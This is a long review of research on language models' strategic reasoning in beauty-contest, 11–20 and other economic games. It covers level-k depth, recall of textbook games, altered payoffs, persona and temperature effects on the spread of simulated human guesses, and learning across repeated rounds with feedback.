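A model might describe ten steps of reasoning but act on only three. To check for this, Zhang and Sarkar had Claude Opus 4.8 extract numbers from each written chain of thought, without showing it the opponent's description or the submitted answer. They then calculated two depths for each trial, one from the written reasoning and one from the answer. If a model in the modified 11–20 game writes that it expects the opponent to ask for 60, which is level 5, its stated depth is 6. If it then asks for 58, its depth in action is also 6.

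When the prompt gave the opponent's level, the depth of reasoning the models wrote down and the depth they acted on were almost identical for all four models, from 1 step to 10. The models therefore probably did not describe deeper reasoning than they acted on, or act on steps they never wrote down. Comparing the reasoning with the answer also helps to locate errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted the wrong number but gave a good reply to its prediction.

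Agreement doesn't prove that the written steps produced the answer. A model could arrive at 58 some other way and then write steps that lead to it. Zhang and Sarkar cite research that found models explaining answers they had already chosen, and claim only that the text and the action are consistent. The comparison also covers only trials in which both numbers matched a single depth. Confused trials are excluded more often, so the true agreement is probably lower. The judge comes from the same model family as one of the four players, although it only had to copy numbers from the text.

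### Random and altered payoffs

Another way to rule out recall is to generate games at random. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) recommends this because the best models may soon master any fixed set of games, and because results from a few textbook games are a poor basis for predicting behavior in real markets and auctions.

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on games with random payoffs in which one player's gain was always the other's loss. The model had to state how often each player should choose each action in equilibrium. An answer counted as correct if the players could gain, on average, less than a tenth of the payoff range by switching strategies. With the best of four attempts at each game counted, the model succeeded in 34% of games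 with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

Nie and colleagues contrast this with the model's perfect record on textbook games and conclude that it had been recalling those answers. The low scores are striking because a simple rule, choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome, succeeds in 72%, 74% and 28% of the same games. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut the model's success rate in the smallest games from 34% to 10%.

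But besides being less familiar than textbook games, many random tables require exact probabilities in a strict output format, whereas the prisoner's dilemma has a single best action. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced a valid answer only 8% of the time. Further training on solved games with two and three actions raised the small model's success in five-action games from 2% to 61%, so it could learn a method that also worked on larger tables.

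Other models handle unfamiliar tables much better. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on all 144 two-player, two-action games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, scored near the maximum throughout. Three other models scored lower, and their scores fell as the equilibrium took more reasoning to find. People's scores fell the same way, so a drop on harder games isn't by itself evidence that a model is relying on recall.

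In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed either the action names or the payoffs in two famous games. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large. Renaming the actions mostly affected the weaker models, particularly Mistral Large. Changing the payoffs caused more difficulty.

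In one altered version of rock-paper-scissors, a win of paper over rock counts triple. At equilibrium, each player chooses scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Many models stayed close to the one-third split that is best in the ordinary game, but the stronger ones adapted better. Zhang and Sarkar's description of this result, that models continue to play the usual strategy, is therefore too sweeping.

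The measure of adaptation is also imperfect, because Georgousis and colleagues treat a shift toward actions with higher payoffs as a sign that a model has recalculated. Paper now offers the biggest win, but its equilibrium share falls from 33% to 20%. Playing more paper works well against an opponent who still plays all three actions equally often, but poorly against one who has solved the new game. Georgousis and colleagues also report limiting replies to 50 tokens, which leaves little room to work out new probabilities.

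The other altered game replaces the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma with those of a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator. Several models did well by cooperating. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 had already cooperated with copies of themselves in every round of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so their cooperation here doesn't show that they were responding to the new payoffs. Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 had mostly defected in the original game, and they often failed to take full advantage of the new payoffs.

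Models can respond poorly to altered payoffs for reasons other than memory. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found this with 12 small open models. One test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting normally earns nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third of the points. In the altered version, rejecting earns 40 points, so a player who wants points should reject any offer below 40.

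Only one model, a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1, switched from rejecting to accepting at 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so it seems to have recalled the human threshold from published work. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40, which matches neither the payoffs nor the human results. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognized the experiments, and their answers did not predict how they played.

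## Attempts to reproduce the spread of human guesses

To use language models in place of human subjects, a researcher has to reproduce the differences between people as well as their average. The guesses of Nagel's students clustered near 33 and 22, with a smaller group around 50 or higher, and hardly anyone guessed the average, 36.73. A model that answered 37 every time would match that average but show none of the variation.

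If 17 simulated players all answer 36.7, the target is about 24 and each of them misses it by about 13, so a guessing strategy tested against them wins outright with any whole number from 11 to 36. Most of those guesses would lose against 17 real students, at least a quarter of whom guessed close to the best number.

### One model family in six sizes

Models from different companies differ in training data and tuning as well as size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, avoided this problem by testing six sizes of one model family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (2024), from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The study also varied the temperature (0.2 to 1.3), the precision at which each parameter is stored (four or eight bits) and the framing of the prompt. It compared base models, which continue a text, with versions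 tuned to follow instructions. Together these settings make 360 combinations.

Most of the measured effects of these settings come from a second game, in which players contribute to a common pot. In that game, instruction tuning had the largest effect on the opening move, raising contributions, and framing had no clear effect overall. For the beauty contest, the paper includes only one neutral prompt. In it, the model is one of 18 players, may guess decimals and must choose the number with the best chance of winning, with no description of the opponents. Thirty copies of a model played in each configuration. The only human data Teo had for comparison were published distributions of guesses, so the test was whether the models' guesses spread as widely as people's and clustered in the same places.

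Each model's guesses clustered on one or two numbers, so the models did not reproduce the spread of human guesses. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 44.44 at every temperature, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014, which rounding alone could produce. By the level-k formula, 44.44 corresponds to 0.3 steps of reasoning, which would make the largest model one of the shallowest reasoners.

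Teo does not discuss a more likely source for the number. It equals 100 × (2/3)², the upper limit left after two rounds of eliminating impossible targets. The model probably took two steps, starting from 100 instead of 50, and then submitted that limit as if it were a forecast. Against Nagel's students, the guess would miss the target by about 20 points. The level-k formula misdescribes this error because it assumes a starting point of 50.

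The 3-billion-parameter version's average guess was about 0.91 with four-bit parameters, 44.51 with eight-bit and 39.16 with sixteen-bit. The formula converts these to 9.9, 0.3 and 0.6 steps of reasoning, although only the rounding of the parameters had changed. Teo treats the lowest average as an artifact and concludes that precision has no systematic effect, but the regression behind that conclusion used data from the contribution game, not the guessing game.

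Teo also reports that larger models guess lower, after excluding the 3-billion and 32-billion versions. The remaining four sizes fall in the expected order at three of the five temperatures, with a p-value of 0.042, or 1/24, which is the chance that four numbers land in one particular order. This would be weak evidence even if Teo had picked those four sizes beforehand, and excluding two of the six because they break the pattern makes it weaker. The older Llama models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested are better evidence that size has an effect.

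### What temperature can do

A language model gives every possible next token a probability P and then draws one. The temperature T changes the probabilities before the draw:

P_T(x) = P(x)^(1/T) / Σ_y P(y)^(1/T).

Suppose a model at T = 1 answers 33 with a probability of 90%, 22 with 9% and 50 with 1%. At T = 1.3, the probabilities become 83%, 14% and 3%. The answers spread out, but their order stays the same, and an unlikely answer remains unlikely. If the model instead answered 44.44 with a probability of 99.99% and one other number the rest of the time, raising T to 1.3 would increase the other number's probability from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,200. Thirty copies of the model would still almost certainly all answer 44.44.

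In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), one model's judgments about the meaning of sentences barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 2. The paper gives the same explanation, that repeated runs of one model vary around a single judgment, whereas people vary because they interpret the sentence differently. In a beauty contest, people also differ in how far they reason and in what they expect of others.

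Raising the temperature can bring a model's answers closer to the human distribution when the model already gives some weight to the answers people choose. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), a model repeated an inventory-ordering experiment, and its orders clustered on a few quantities that people chose less often. A higher temperature spread the orders out and made their distribution more like the human one.

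*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested models on a game in which players should choose between two actions at random with fixed probabilities. When the prompt stated the probabilities, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1 cut the average error of Qwen3.8, an open model, from 17.6 to 9.1 percentage points. The error of Nemotron, another open model, fell only from 36.7 to 29.8 points. At every temperature, Nemotron chose the action that should have been less likely in about 37% of its replies, because it favored the action whose probability the prompt named, even when that probability was low.

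Temperature could produce several peaks in a model's guesses if the model reasons in words before it answers. Temperature affects the choice of every word, and a different word early on could lead the model to stop after one step of reasoning instead of two. Teo found no single configuration that reproduced the human pattern, but the prompt asked for only a number, which may have discouraged written reasoning.

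### Pooling different configurations

Pooling several configurations can produce several peaks if each configuration's guesses form one peak. Teo reports that pooling raises relative dispersion from 0.109 for a single configuration to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. Teo gives no formula for relative dispersion and does not say which game the figures come from. If the measure is the standard deviation divided by the width of the permitted range, the human value would correspond to a standard deviation of 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

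Matching the dispersion is a much weaker test than matching the distribution. If half the players in a group guess 17 and half guess 57, the average is 37 and the standard deviation is 20. That group would match Nagel's students on the average and probably on the spread, but nobody in it guesses near 33 or 22. Teo concludes that a pooled population can simulate both the spread and the structure of human play, but the dispersion figures support only the claim about spread.

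Why the members of the pool differ also matters. A guess of 0.91 from a badly compressed model widens the distribution as much as the same guess from a person who has reasoned all the way to the equilibrium, but the model and the person would react differently to a change in the rules. The researcher also decides how many copies of each configuration to include, and nothing about the models determines those shares. A good match may therefore only mean that the researcher chose shares that fit a result already known.

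### Are the models "static" players?

The title of Teo's paper makes the stronger claim that the models are static level-k players. A static player recalls a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and keeps it from round to round, whatever the other players do.

The evidence comes from a public goods game in which four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group receives 1.6 in total but the contributor gets back only 0.4. In the human data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Among the models, the average contribution rose at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. The steepest fall in any configuration was 0.63 tokens a round.

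The models clearly failed to reproduce the human decline. It is harder to say whether they kept a fixed depth of reasoning, because contributions depend on willingness to share as well as reasoning. Teo measured how strongly a model's contribution rises with the stated average of the others, and treats a steeper slope as greater depth. The slope was 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5-billion version and 0.47 to 0.70 for the 32-billion version, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. But a perfectly calculating, selfish player would contribute nothing whatever the others gave, so the slope would be zero. The larger model matches people by reciprocating, which is different from thinking more steps ahead.

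Contributions may also have stayed flat because all four players in a group ran on the same configuration. If every player contributes about 12 tokens and sees the others do the same, even a player that updates its beliefs after each round has little reason to change its forecast. People, by contrast, tend to meet someone who gives less than they do. Mixed groups would help to distinguish between these explanations. Teo also includes a prompt for having a model predict the others' next contributions, which could test belief updating more directly, but reports no results from it.

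Two further results support the idea of a recalled response. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, as theory predicts, but it generally contributed the same amount even when the prompt announced the last round. A player reasoning backward from the end would stop contributing in that round. Teo notes that stronger models in another benchmark defect in the last round, so the result may not hold beyond older models of this size.

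People's guesses fall when they repeat the beauty contest. The models played it only once, so this evidence cannot show whether Qwen's guesses would also fall.

### Personas of students and experts

Another way to make simulated players differ is to give each one a persona, a description in the prompt of who it is supposed to be. In *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames*, Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025) tried this in the two-player game, where 0 can never lose. They compared the models with the 132 students and 130 professionals in Grosskopf and Nagel's experiment.

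Four models from 2024 first played 25 rounds each without a persona. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o then played 15 games as first-year students who knew no game theory and 15 as professors who were experts in it. The researchers disguised the description of the game to make it harder to recall. Each agent predicted its opponent's guess before choosing its own. The software then counted the nested beliefs in the agent's explanation, such as what one player thinks the other expects.

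The table lists the mean guesses, the level that the usual formula assigns to each mean, and the average number of nested beliefs. The "halving steps" column is not in the paper. It uses the small-group formula for hitting the target exactly. Under that formula, a player in a two-player game with p = 2/3 should guess half the other player's number.

| Player | Mean guess | Level by 50·pᵏ | Halving steps from 50 | Nested beliefs |
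|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human students | 35.57 | 0.84 | 0.49 | n/a |
| Human professionals | 27.73 | 1.45 | 0.85 | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, no persona | 29.7 | 1.28 | 0.75 | 2.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku as student | 28.9 | 1.35 | 0.79 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku as professional | 25.2 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 2.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no persona | 22.9 | 1.92 | 1.13 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o mini, no persona | 15.3 | 2.92 | 1.71 | 2.57 |
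| GPT-4o, no persona | 11.2 | 3.69 | 2.16 | 2.27 |
| GPT-4o as student | 14.0 | 3.14 | 1.84 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4o as professional | 10.5 | 3.85 | 2.25 | 2.40 |

Both models guessed lower as professionals than as students, and Trencsenyi and colleagues say that the personas successfully mirrored the human gap. The models' gaps run in the same direction but are only 3.5 and 3.7 points, compared with 7.8 between the human groups in the table. The personas also did little to change each model's baseline guess. GPT-4o playing a student with no training guessed 14, far below the human professionals.

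The gap between the human groups is probably wider still. Alekseenko and colleagues give the professionals' mean in the same experiment as 21.73, not 27.73. Over a third of the professionals chose 0, so a mean of 27.73 would require the rest to average about 44, higher than the average of roughly 39 among students who did not choose 0. With a mean of 21.73, the rest would average about 34, which is much more plausible. If 21.73 is correct, the human groups differ by almost 14 points, nearly four times as much as the models did.

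Similar means can come from different distributions of guesses. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mean of 25.2 as a professional is near the human mean, whichever human figure is right, but the human mean combines a large group who guessed 0 with people who guessed much higher. No model ever chose 0, with or without a persona. Assigning the professionals a level of 1.45 also obscures the group at 0, since no finite level corresponds to that guess.

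The counts of nested beliefs give some information that the levels do not. Without a persona, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku described almost the same number of beliefs, but GPT-4o guessed 11.2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed 29.7. For GPT-4o, the number of halving steps is close to the number of counted beliefs in all three conditions, so it may have taken about two steps while allowing for the effect of its own number on the average, rather than the nearly four steps that the usual formula gives. The other three models show no such match, and GPT-4o's could be a coincidence.

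Personas based on real individuals have had limited success in other games. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave models the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 participants in a coordination experiment. This made the models behave more like people, but they still did much worse than people when players earned more by choosing differently from each other. Gao and colleagues found that such descriptions added no variety in the 11–20 game.

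### Nagel's experiment in a larger benchmark

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Nagel's experiment along with 11 other classic studies. Simulated participants guessed over several rounds with feedback, with p at 1/2, 2/3 or 4/3. The ten models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5 nano. Each model received four kinds of prompt: no identity; an instruction to act as a human participant; that instruction plus an age, gender and education drawn from the original sample; and all of this plus a life story.

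The main score measures whether the simulated data lead to the same scientific conclusion as the human data. For each statistical test, the software estimates the probabilities that an effect is positive, negative or absent, once from the people (h) and once from the models (a). The score is

S = π_h₊·π_a₊ + π_h₋·π_a₋ + π_h₀·π_a₀.

If the human data make a positive effect nearly certain, the score is close to the probability of a positive effect given the models' data. Data that favored none of the three possibilities would score 1/3.

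Liu and colleagues report no separate score for the beauty contest. They group it with the prisoner's dilemma, a study of ultimatum and dictator games, and a trust game. Their ten models' scores for this group average 0.35 with no identity, 0.31 with the instruction to act as a human, 0.36 with demographic details and 0.37 with a life story. These averages are close to the score uninformative data would get, though the comparison is rough because of how the benchmark combines tests.

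Across all 12 studies, demographic details raised the scores of nine of the ten models. In the strategic games they helped five and hurt four, so most of the benefit came from the other studies. Simply telling models to act as a human participant made some of them clearly worse. Liu and colleagues suspect that this instruction leads models to overestimate how rational people are, which in a beauty contest would mean guessing too low. Temperature made almost no difference. When Mistral Small Creative was given no identity, its strategic score stayed at 0.52 or 0.53 at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0.

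Liu and colleagues also tested a mixture, drawing one of the ten models at random for each response. They report that it did almost as badly as the worst single models, with an overall score of about 0.26, and argue that the models' conflicting habits cancel out. The leaderboard gives reason to doubt this. The mixture with life stories scored 0.72 on cognition, 0.33 on strategic games and 0.31 on social psychology, which average 0.45, but its listed total is 0.26. Each single model's total does equal the average of its three scores. In the strategic games, the mixture scored between 0.28 and 0.34, slightly below the typical single model.

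This doesn't contradict Teo's result on pooling, because the two studies use different measures. Mixing models widens the spread of answers, which raises Teo's measure of dispersion. The wider spread also makes an effect harder to detect statistically, which can lower the benchmark's score. Liu and colleagues prefer their measure because much of the variation in human answers is irrelevant to the hypothesis under test. That is reasonable for a study of framing effects, but in a beauty contest the variation is a large part of the finding. They state that their reconstruction aims to reproduce clustering and the direction of change, not the exact distribution of guesses.

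A model can recognize a famous experiment and still reproduce its results poorly. DeepSeek V3.2 identified the source of the trust game in 95% of runs but scored only 0.29 on reproducing its results. Liu and colleagues did not check whether models could identify the source of the beauty contest.

### Fitting the mixture to people

In the beauty contest, a higher temperature can widen an existing peak in a model's guesses, a persona can shift it by a few points, and pooling can add more peaks. None of these methods determines how many players belong at each peak, so that has to come from human data.

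*General Social Agents* applies this approach to level-k reasoning. It prompts a model with personas that reason at different levels, and sets each persona's share of the population to fit human choices in the 11–20 game. In 1,500 new games, the resulting population predicts people's first choices better than the same model without the personas. Because these games are new, the population cannot succeed just by repeating the distribution of choices used to set the shares.

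Nagel's data allow a small test of the same kind. A cognitive hierarchy model with τ = 1.1 matches her students' average guess of 36.73 for p = 2/3. With the same τ, it predicts an average of about 31 for p = 1/2, while her other students averaged 27.05, so the model predicts about 60% of the drop. Teo's beauty contest used only p = 2/3, so even if a pool of Qwen configurations matched people there, it would still need to be tested on whether its guesses fall about as much as people's do when the multiplier changes.

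## Repeated rounds with feedback

When people repeat the beauty contest and see the results of each round, their guesses fall toward the equilibrium of 0, and language models' guesses do too. A group can get close to 0 without anyone in it reasoning more than one step ahead, so falling guesses are not enough to support some researchers' interpretation that the models are learning to reason more deeply.

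### Nine models from 2023 in one group

*Economics Arena for Large Language Models* (Guo, Bu and colleagues, 2024) had nine models play against each other, which avoids some of the problems of self-play. *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests* (Lu, 2024; revised version in *Economics and Business Review*, 2025) reanalyzed the data with methods economists use for human players. Lu belonged to the original team, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

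The prompt told each model to play as rationally as possible and to maximize its chance of winning a prize. The multiplier p was 2/3. The highest permitted number varied randomly between games, and Lu rescaled the guesses to the usual range of 0 to 100. The table shows the results of 150 one-shot games and Guo and colleagues' count of how often each model broke the rules or the answer format.

| Model | Mean guess | Median guess | Runs with a violation (%) |
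|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 38.9 | 33.3 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 41.1 | 44.4 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 41.6 | 33.3 | 0 |
| Claude Instant | 47.7 | 49.3 | 0 |
| PaLM 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 30 |
| Baichuan 2 | 51.2 | 50.0 | 0 |
| ChatGLM3 | 52.0 | 51.7 | 15 |
| Llama 2 | 59.5 | 62.7 | 84 |
| ChatGLM2 | n/a | n/a | 100 |

All eight means are higher than the mean of 36.7 for Nagel's students. Lu uses the usual formula and puts the models' average depth between level 0 and level 1. If levels are counted from the top of the range instead of the middle, the averages are between 1 and 2.5. The choice of starting point matters most for GPT-4, whose most common guess was about 44. This is the highest guess left after two rounds of elimination, and Teo's largest Qwen model gave the same answer.

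These guesses average about 47, so the target was usually a little above 30. GPT-3.5's typical guess of 33 was nearly right, while GPT-4's was 13 points too high. When only the five better models played, GPT-3.5 won 41% of the prize money over 100 games, Claude 2 won 37% and GPT-4 won 17%. GPT-4 lost because its guesses were too far from the equilibrium, which is the opposite of overshoot.

GPT-4 did better when Guo and colleagues told each model that its opponents were rational and matched it with four programmed players who always chose 0. GPT-4 and Claude 2 came closest to 0, though no model consistently chose it. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step brought its choices almost to 0.

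In the repeated version, the nine models played 30 sessions of six rounds. Before each guess, the prompt gave every player's number, the average, the target and the winner from up to three earlier rounds. By the sixth round, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 and Claude Instant were guessing close to 0. Llama 2 mostly failed to finish, and ChatGLM3 did not respond sensibly to the history.

### Falling guesses at a constant depth

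Suppose a group's average guess is 36 in the first round, and in each later round everyone guesses two thirds of the previous round's average. That guess equals the previous round's target, which most experiments announce. The second column of the table shows how the average falls.

| Round | Average, one step per round | Level by 50·pᵏ | Average, two steps per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0.8 | 36 |
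| 2 | 24 | 1.8 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

These players do the same thing every round and only their starting point changes, so they seem to gain a level each round when levels are measured from 50. Their guesses are also always one round behind. In round 2 they all guess 24, which was the right answer to round 1, but the target is now 16.

If players' depth of reasoning grew from round to round, their guesses would shrink as a fraction of the previous round's average, for example from 2/3 in one round to 4/9 in the next and 8/27 in the one after. Nagel's human groups showed little sign of this.

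Lu applied this test by measuring each guess from the previous round's average. The models' average levels stayed between 0 and 1.4, so guesses fell mostly because the starting point moved. A group that opens at 47 and takes one step per round reaches about 6 by the sixth round, and one that takes 1.4 steps per round reaches about 3.

Depth increased somewhat within that narrow range. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply than GPT-3.5 in the first round but more deeply from the second round on. GPT-3.5 still won more in every round, probably because the weaker models kept the average up. When the average hardly moves, the previous round's target is still about right, and a player who reasons one step further guesses too low.

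Guo and colleagues used the speed of convergence as a measure of rationality, which can also mislead. In their abstract they call GPT-4 a fast learner, but in their results they describe its learning as much slower than that of most other models, because its guesses were already near 0 at the start. A model that opens with a poor guess has more room to improve. Feedback also helps it a great deal when the other four players always guess 0. If it guesses 50, the target is 6.7, and if it then guesses 6.7, the next target is 0.9.

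### Changing who is in the group

Lu then ran a second experiment with GPT-3.5 as the stronger model and PaLM as the weaker one. Groups of ten played five rounds on a scale from 0 to 100, with the full history visible. In three of the set-ups, programmed players who always chose 0 filled nine, five or one of the ten places. Lu stated in the prompt that some opponents would choose 0, but not how many.

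GPT-3.5's guesses fell fastest when nine opponents were fixed at 0 and slowest when only one was. Lu attributes this to strategic uncertainty, since fixed opponents are easier to predict. But fixed opponents also lower the average directly. By Lu's formula, a model that guesses the previous round's target will cut its guess to 7% of its previous guess with nine fixed opponents, 33% with five, and 60% with one. The observed order would therefore appear even if uncertainty had no effect. Isolating the effect of uncertainty would require keeping the number of fixed opponents the same and varying what the models know about them.

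In the group with five fixed players, GPT-3.5 made little use of what it knew about its opponents. Its copies opened at about 66.7, which made the average 33.3 and the target 22.2. They guessed 22.2 in the next round, when the target was 7.4, and the fixed players, who guessed 0, won again. In Lu's results, GPT-3.5 never won a round in this set-up. A copy that expected the other four to guess the previous target could have won the second round alone by guessing about 6. The copies' written reasons mentioned the fixed players at first, but referred mainly to the last average and target once results were available.

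PaLM chose 50 in the first round and then either stayed there or copied the winning number, 0. Choosing 0 gave it a share of the prize. Lu reports that PaLM sometimes earned at least as much as GPT-3.5, although it was less strategic by Lu's measure.

In the other five set-ups, all ten players were language models. Ten, nine, five, one or none of them were copies of GPT-3.5, and the rest were copies of PaLM. Ten copies of GPT-3.5 lowered their guesses steadily, while ten copies of PaLM stayed near 50 for all five rounds. When the two were mixed, both models' guesses fell, usually faster than in groups with only one model. A single GPT-3.5 player was enough to make nine PaLM players lower their guesses.

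Lu concludes that mixed groups learn faster and suggests that this supports mixed-ability classes in schools. The support is weak, because imitation is a simpler explanation for the result. If ten PaLM players all guess 50, they tie, and the history lists 50 as the winning number. If one of the ten is instead GPT-3.5 and opens at 66.7, the first target is 34.4. GPT-3.5 guesses 34.4 in the second round and wins, so the PaLM players have a lower winning number to copy in the third. PaLM's stated reasons fit this account, since they often include a prediction that other players will choose the last winning number again.

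### Eleven copies over ten rounds

Kader and Lee used newer models and longer sessions. Each of their six models played ten rounds in a group of 11 copies, once with p = 2/3 and once with p = 4/3. After each round, a player learned the average, the target and whether it had won, but not the winning number or the other guesses. Ho, Camerer and Weigelt gave people the same feedback in 1998.

With p = 2/3, o1-preview made the lowest first guess, at about level 2, and its guesses also fell fastest. The other models started between level 0 and roughly level 2. By round 10, every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash was guessing 0 or very close to it, and the reasoning models generally got there before the standard ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash ended at about level 3, a guess of roughly 15.

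With p = 4/3, the models mostly started around level 0, as they had in one-shot play. All but Gemini 1.5 Flash again reached the equilibrium, which is 100 for this value of p.

Kader and Lee conclude that with enough feedback, models learn to reason at higher orders. But guessing the previous round's target each time would produce much the same end points. A group that opens at 50 and does this reaches 1.3 by round 10 when p is 2/3, and hits the maximum of 100 in round 4 when p is 4/3. The announced target also shows the models which way to go, which removes what seems to have been the main difficulty of the upward version in one-shot play.

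The same arithmetic makes Gemini 1.5 Flash's result look worse than "level 3" suggests. If it opened at 50, it took only about a third of a step per round. After an average of 30, for example, it would have guessed around 26, although the prompt had just included the target, 20.

How quickly the other models approached 0 is more informative than their final guesses. A group that gets close to 0 well before round 10 must be taking more than one step of reasoning per round or jumping straight to the equilibrium. Unlike Nagel and Lu, Kader and Lee did not estimate depth from the previous average, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations. A model that recognizes the game after a few rounds and answers 0 would appear to be learning quickly from feedback.

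Kader and Lee judge the reasoning models' opening guesses and rate of decline with p = 2/3 to be similar to those of people in the 1998 sessions. With p = 4/3, the models seemed to converge faster than people. Both models and people moved faster in this upward version than with p = 2/3, as expected from the arithmetic.

The prompt complicates this comparison. It described the other ten players as human, although they were copies of the model. It also stated that all rounds were independent and that decisions in one would not affect later ones. A model that took this literally would have had less reason to use the history, so the prompt may have slowed some models down.

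### What self-play cannot show

Copies of the same model share habits, so it is hard for one copy to do better than the rest. If all 11 copies guess 24, the target is 16 and every copy misses it by 8 points, but none is closer than the others. Kader and Lee's rules break ties by picking one winner at random, so one copy is told that it won and ten are told that they lost, all for the same guess. This feedback carries no information about how good the guess was.

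Chance differences in rounding can also decide the winner. Lu found that copies of GPT-3.5 gave the same guess to different numbers of decimal places. When everyone guesses roughly the last target and the new target is lower, the copy that happened to round down wins.

A falling average also doesn't show why a model lowers its guess. The model might expect the others to lower theirs, repeat the previous round's target, or remember that the answer is 0. In self-play with p below 1, each of these habits lowers the average, which makes the habit look correct. For repeated play, Liu and colleagues check only whether guesses move toward the equilibrium, so all three habits would pass their benchmark.

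Testing whether a model adjusts requires opponents who don't share its habits. For example, nine programmed players could guess 50 in every round, so that the model would always hit the target by guessing about 32. A model that adjusts should settle near 32, while one that expects guesses to keep falling will guess too low. Any whole number from 12 to 49 wins, but 0 loses every time because it makes the target 30, which is closer to 50 than to 0.

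*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) includes an example of a newer model that may not make this adjustment. The paper pairs different models for five rounds of a two-player game, with a score of 100 minus the distance from the target. Under this scoring, 0 loses the special advantage it has in the usual two-player game, and the best reply is half of the opponent's guess. In the example, gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, chose 0 against a Llama model in both of the first two rounds. Its stated reason was that a rational opponent would exploit any other number. In this single example, the model based its guess on the equilibrium rather than on what its opponent had done.

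Testing a model against opponents who always guess 50 still can't distinguish prediction from copying, since a model that repeats the last target also settles at about 32. To distinguish them, the opponents' guesses have to change in a predictable way. If the nine opponents alternate between 50 and 10, a model that predicts the alternation can guess about 32 in one round and 6 in the next, and win both. A model that repeats the last target will guess about 8 when the others are at 50 and about 31 when they are at 10. It misses by more than 22 points every time and never wins.

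A version without feedback would also be a useful control. Roberto Weber ran one with people in 2003 and found that their guesses still moved toward the equilibrium, though less than with full information. If models' guesses also fell without feedback, learning about the other players could not explain all of the decline in sessions with feedback.

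## Predicting opponents or following the trend

Suppose the average guess in a repeated beauty contest with p = 0.8 has gone from 50 to 40 to 32. A player who extends the series by the same ratio forecasts 25.6 for the next round. A player who reasons about the others makes the same forecast, because they have just seen a target of 25.6 and are likely to guess it. The two methods give different forecasts only when something changes the others' incentives but not the past averages. If the organizer now announces p = 1.2, extending the series still gives 25.6, while a player who expects the others to best-reply to an average of 32 forecasts about 38.

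Falling guesses in repeated beauty contests are consistent with both predicting opponents and following the trend. Two experiments give more evidence by changing how a model uses past rounds. One makes GPT-4 simulate its opponents before it moves, and the other rearranges the past rounds that GPT-5 sees.

### Simulating each opponent before guessing

*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure in which software prompts an ordinary model in a loop. At K = 1, the model receives the rules and the past rounds and gives a number. At K = 2, the software opens a separate session for each opponent, supplies that opponent's past choices and prompts the model for that opponent's next number. It then adds these answers to the real player's prompt as the prediction of "another game expert" and requests the number most likely to be close to the target. At K = 3, each simulated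 opponent goes through the K = 2 procedure before it answers. K = 1 involves no prediction of opponents, so K = 2 is one step of reasoning about others and K = 3 is two.

In an example from the paper, the simulated opponents choose 50, 57, 45 and 55. The model averages these to 51.75, multiplies by 0.8 and chooses 41 or 42. It doesn't include its own guess in the average, which would lower the exact answer to 39.4.

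The test game has five players, ten rounds and p = 0.8. Players choose whole numbers from 1 to 100 and see everyone's choices after each round. In each pairing, one player uses one prompting method and the four opponents share another. All five players run on GPT-4, and each pairing lasts ten games, or 100 rounds. The table gives each method's win rate, averaged over seven kinds of opponents, and the depth of its first-round guess, calculated with the usual formula.

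| Method | What it adds | Rounds won (%) | First-round depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | 16 | 0.25 |
| Reflexion | A summary of lessons after each round | 24 | 0.45 |
| Self-Refine | Advice on a draft answer | 37 | 0.89 |
| Prediction first | A forecast of the opponents' choices in the same reply | 40 | 0.57 |
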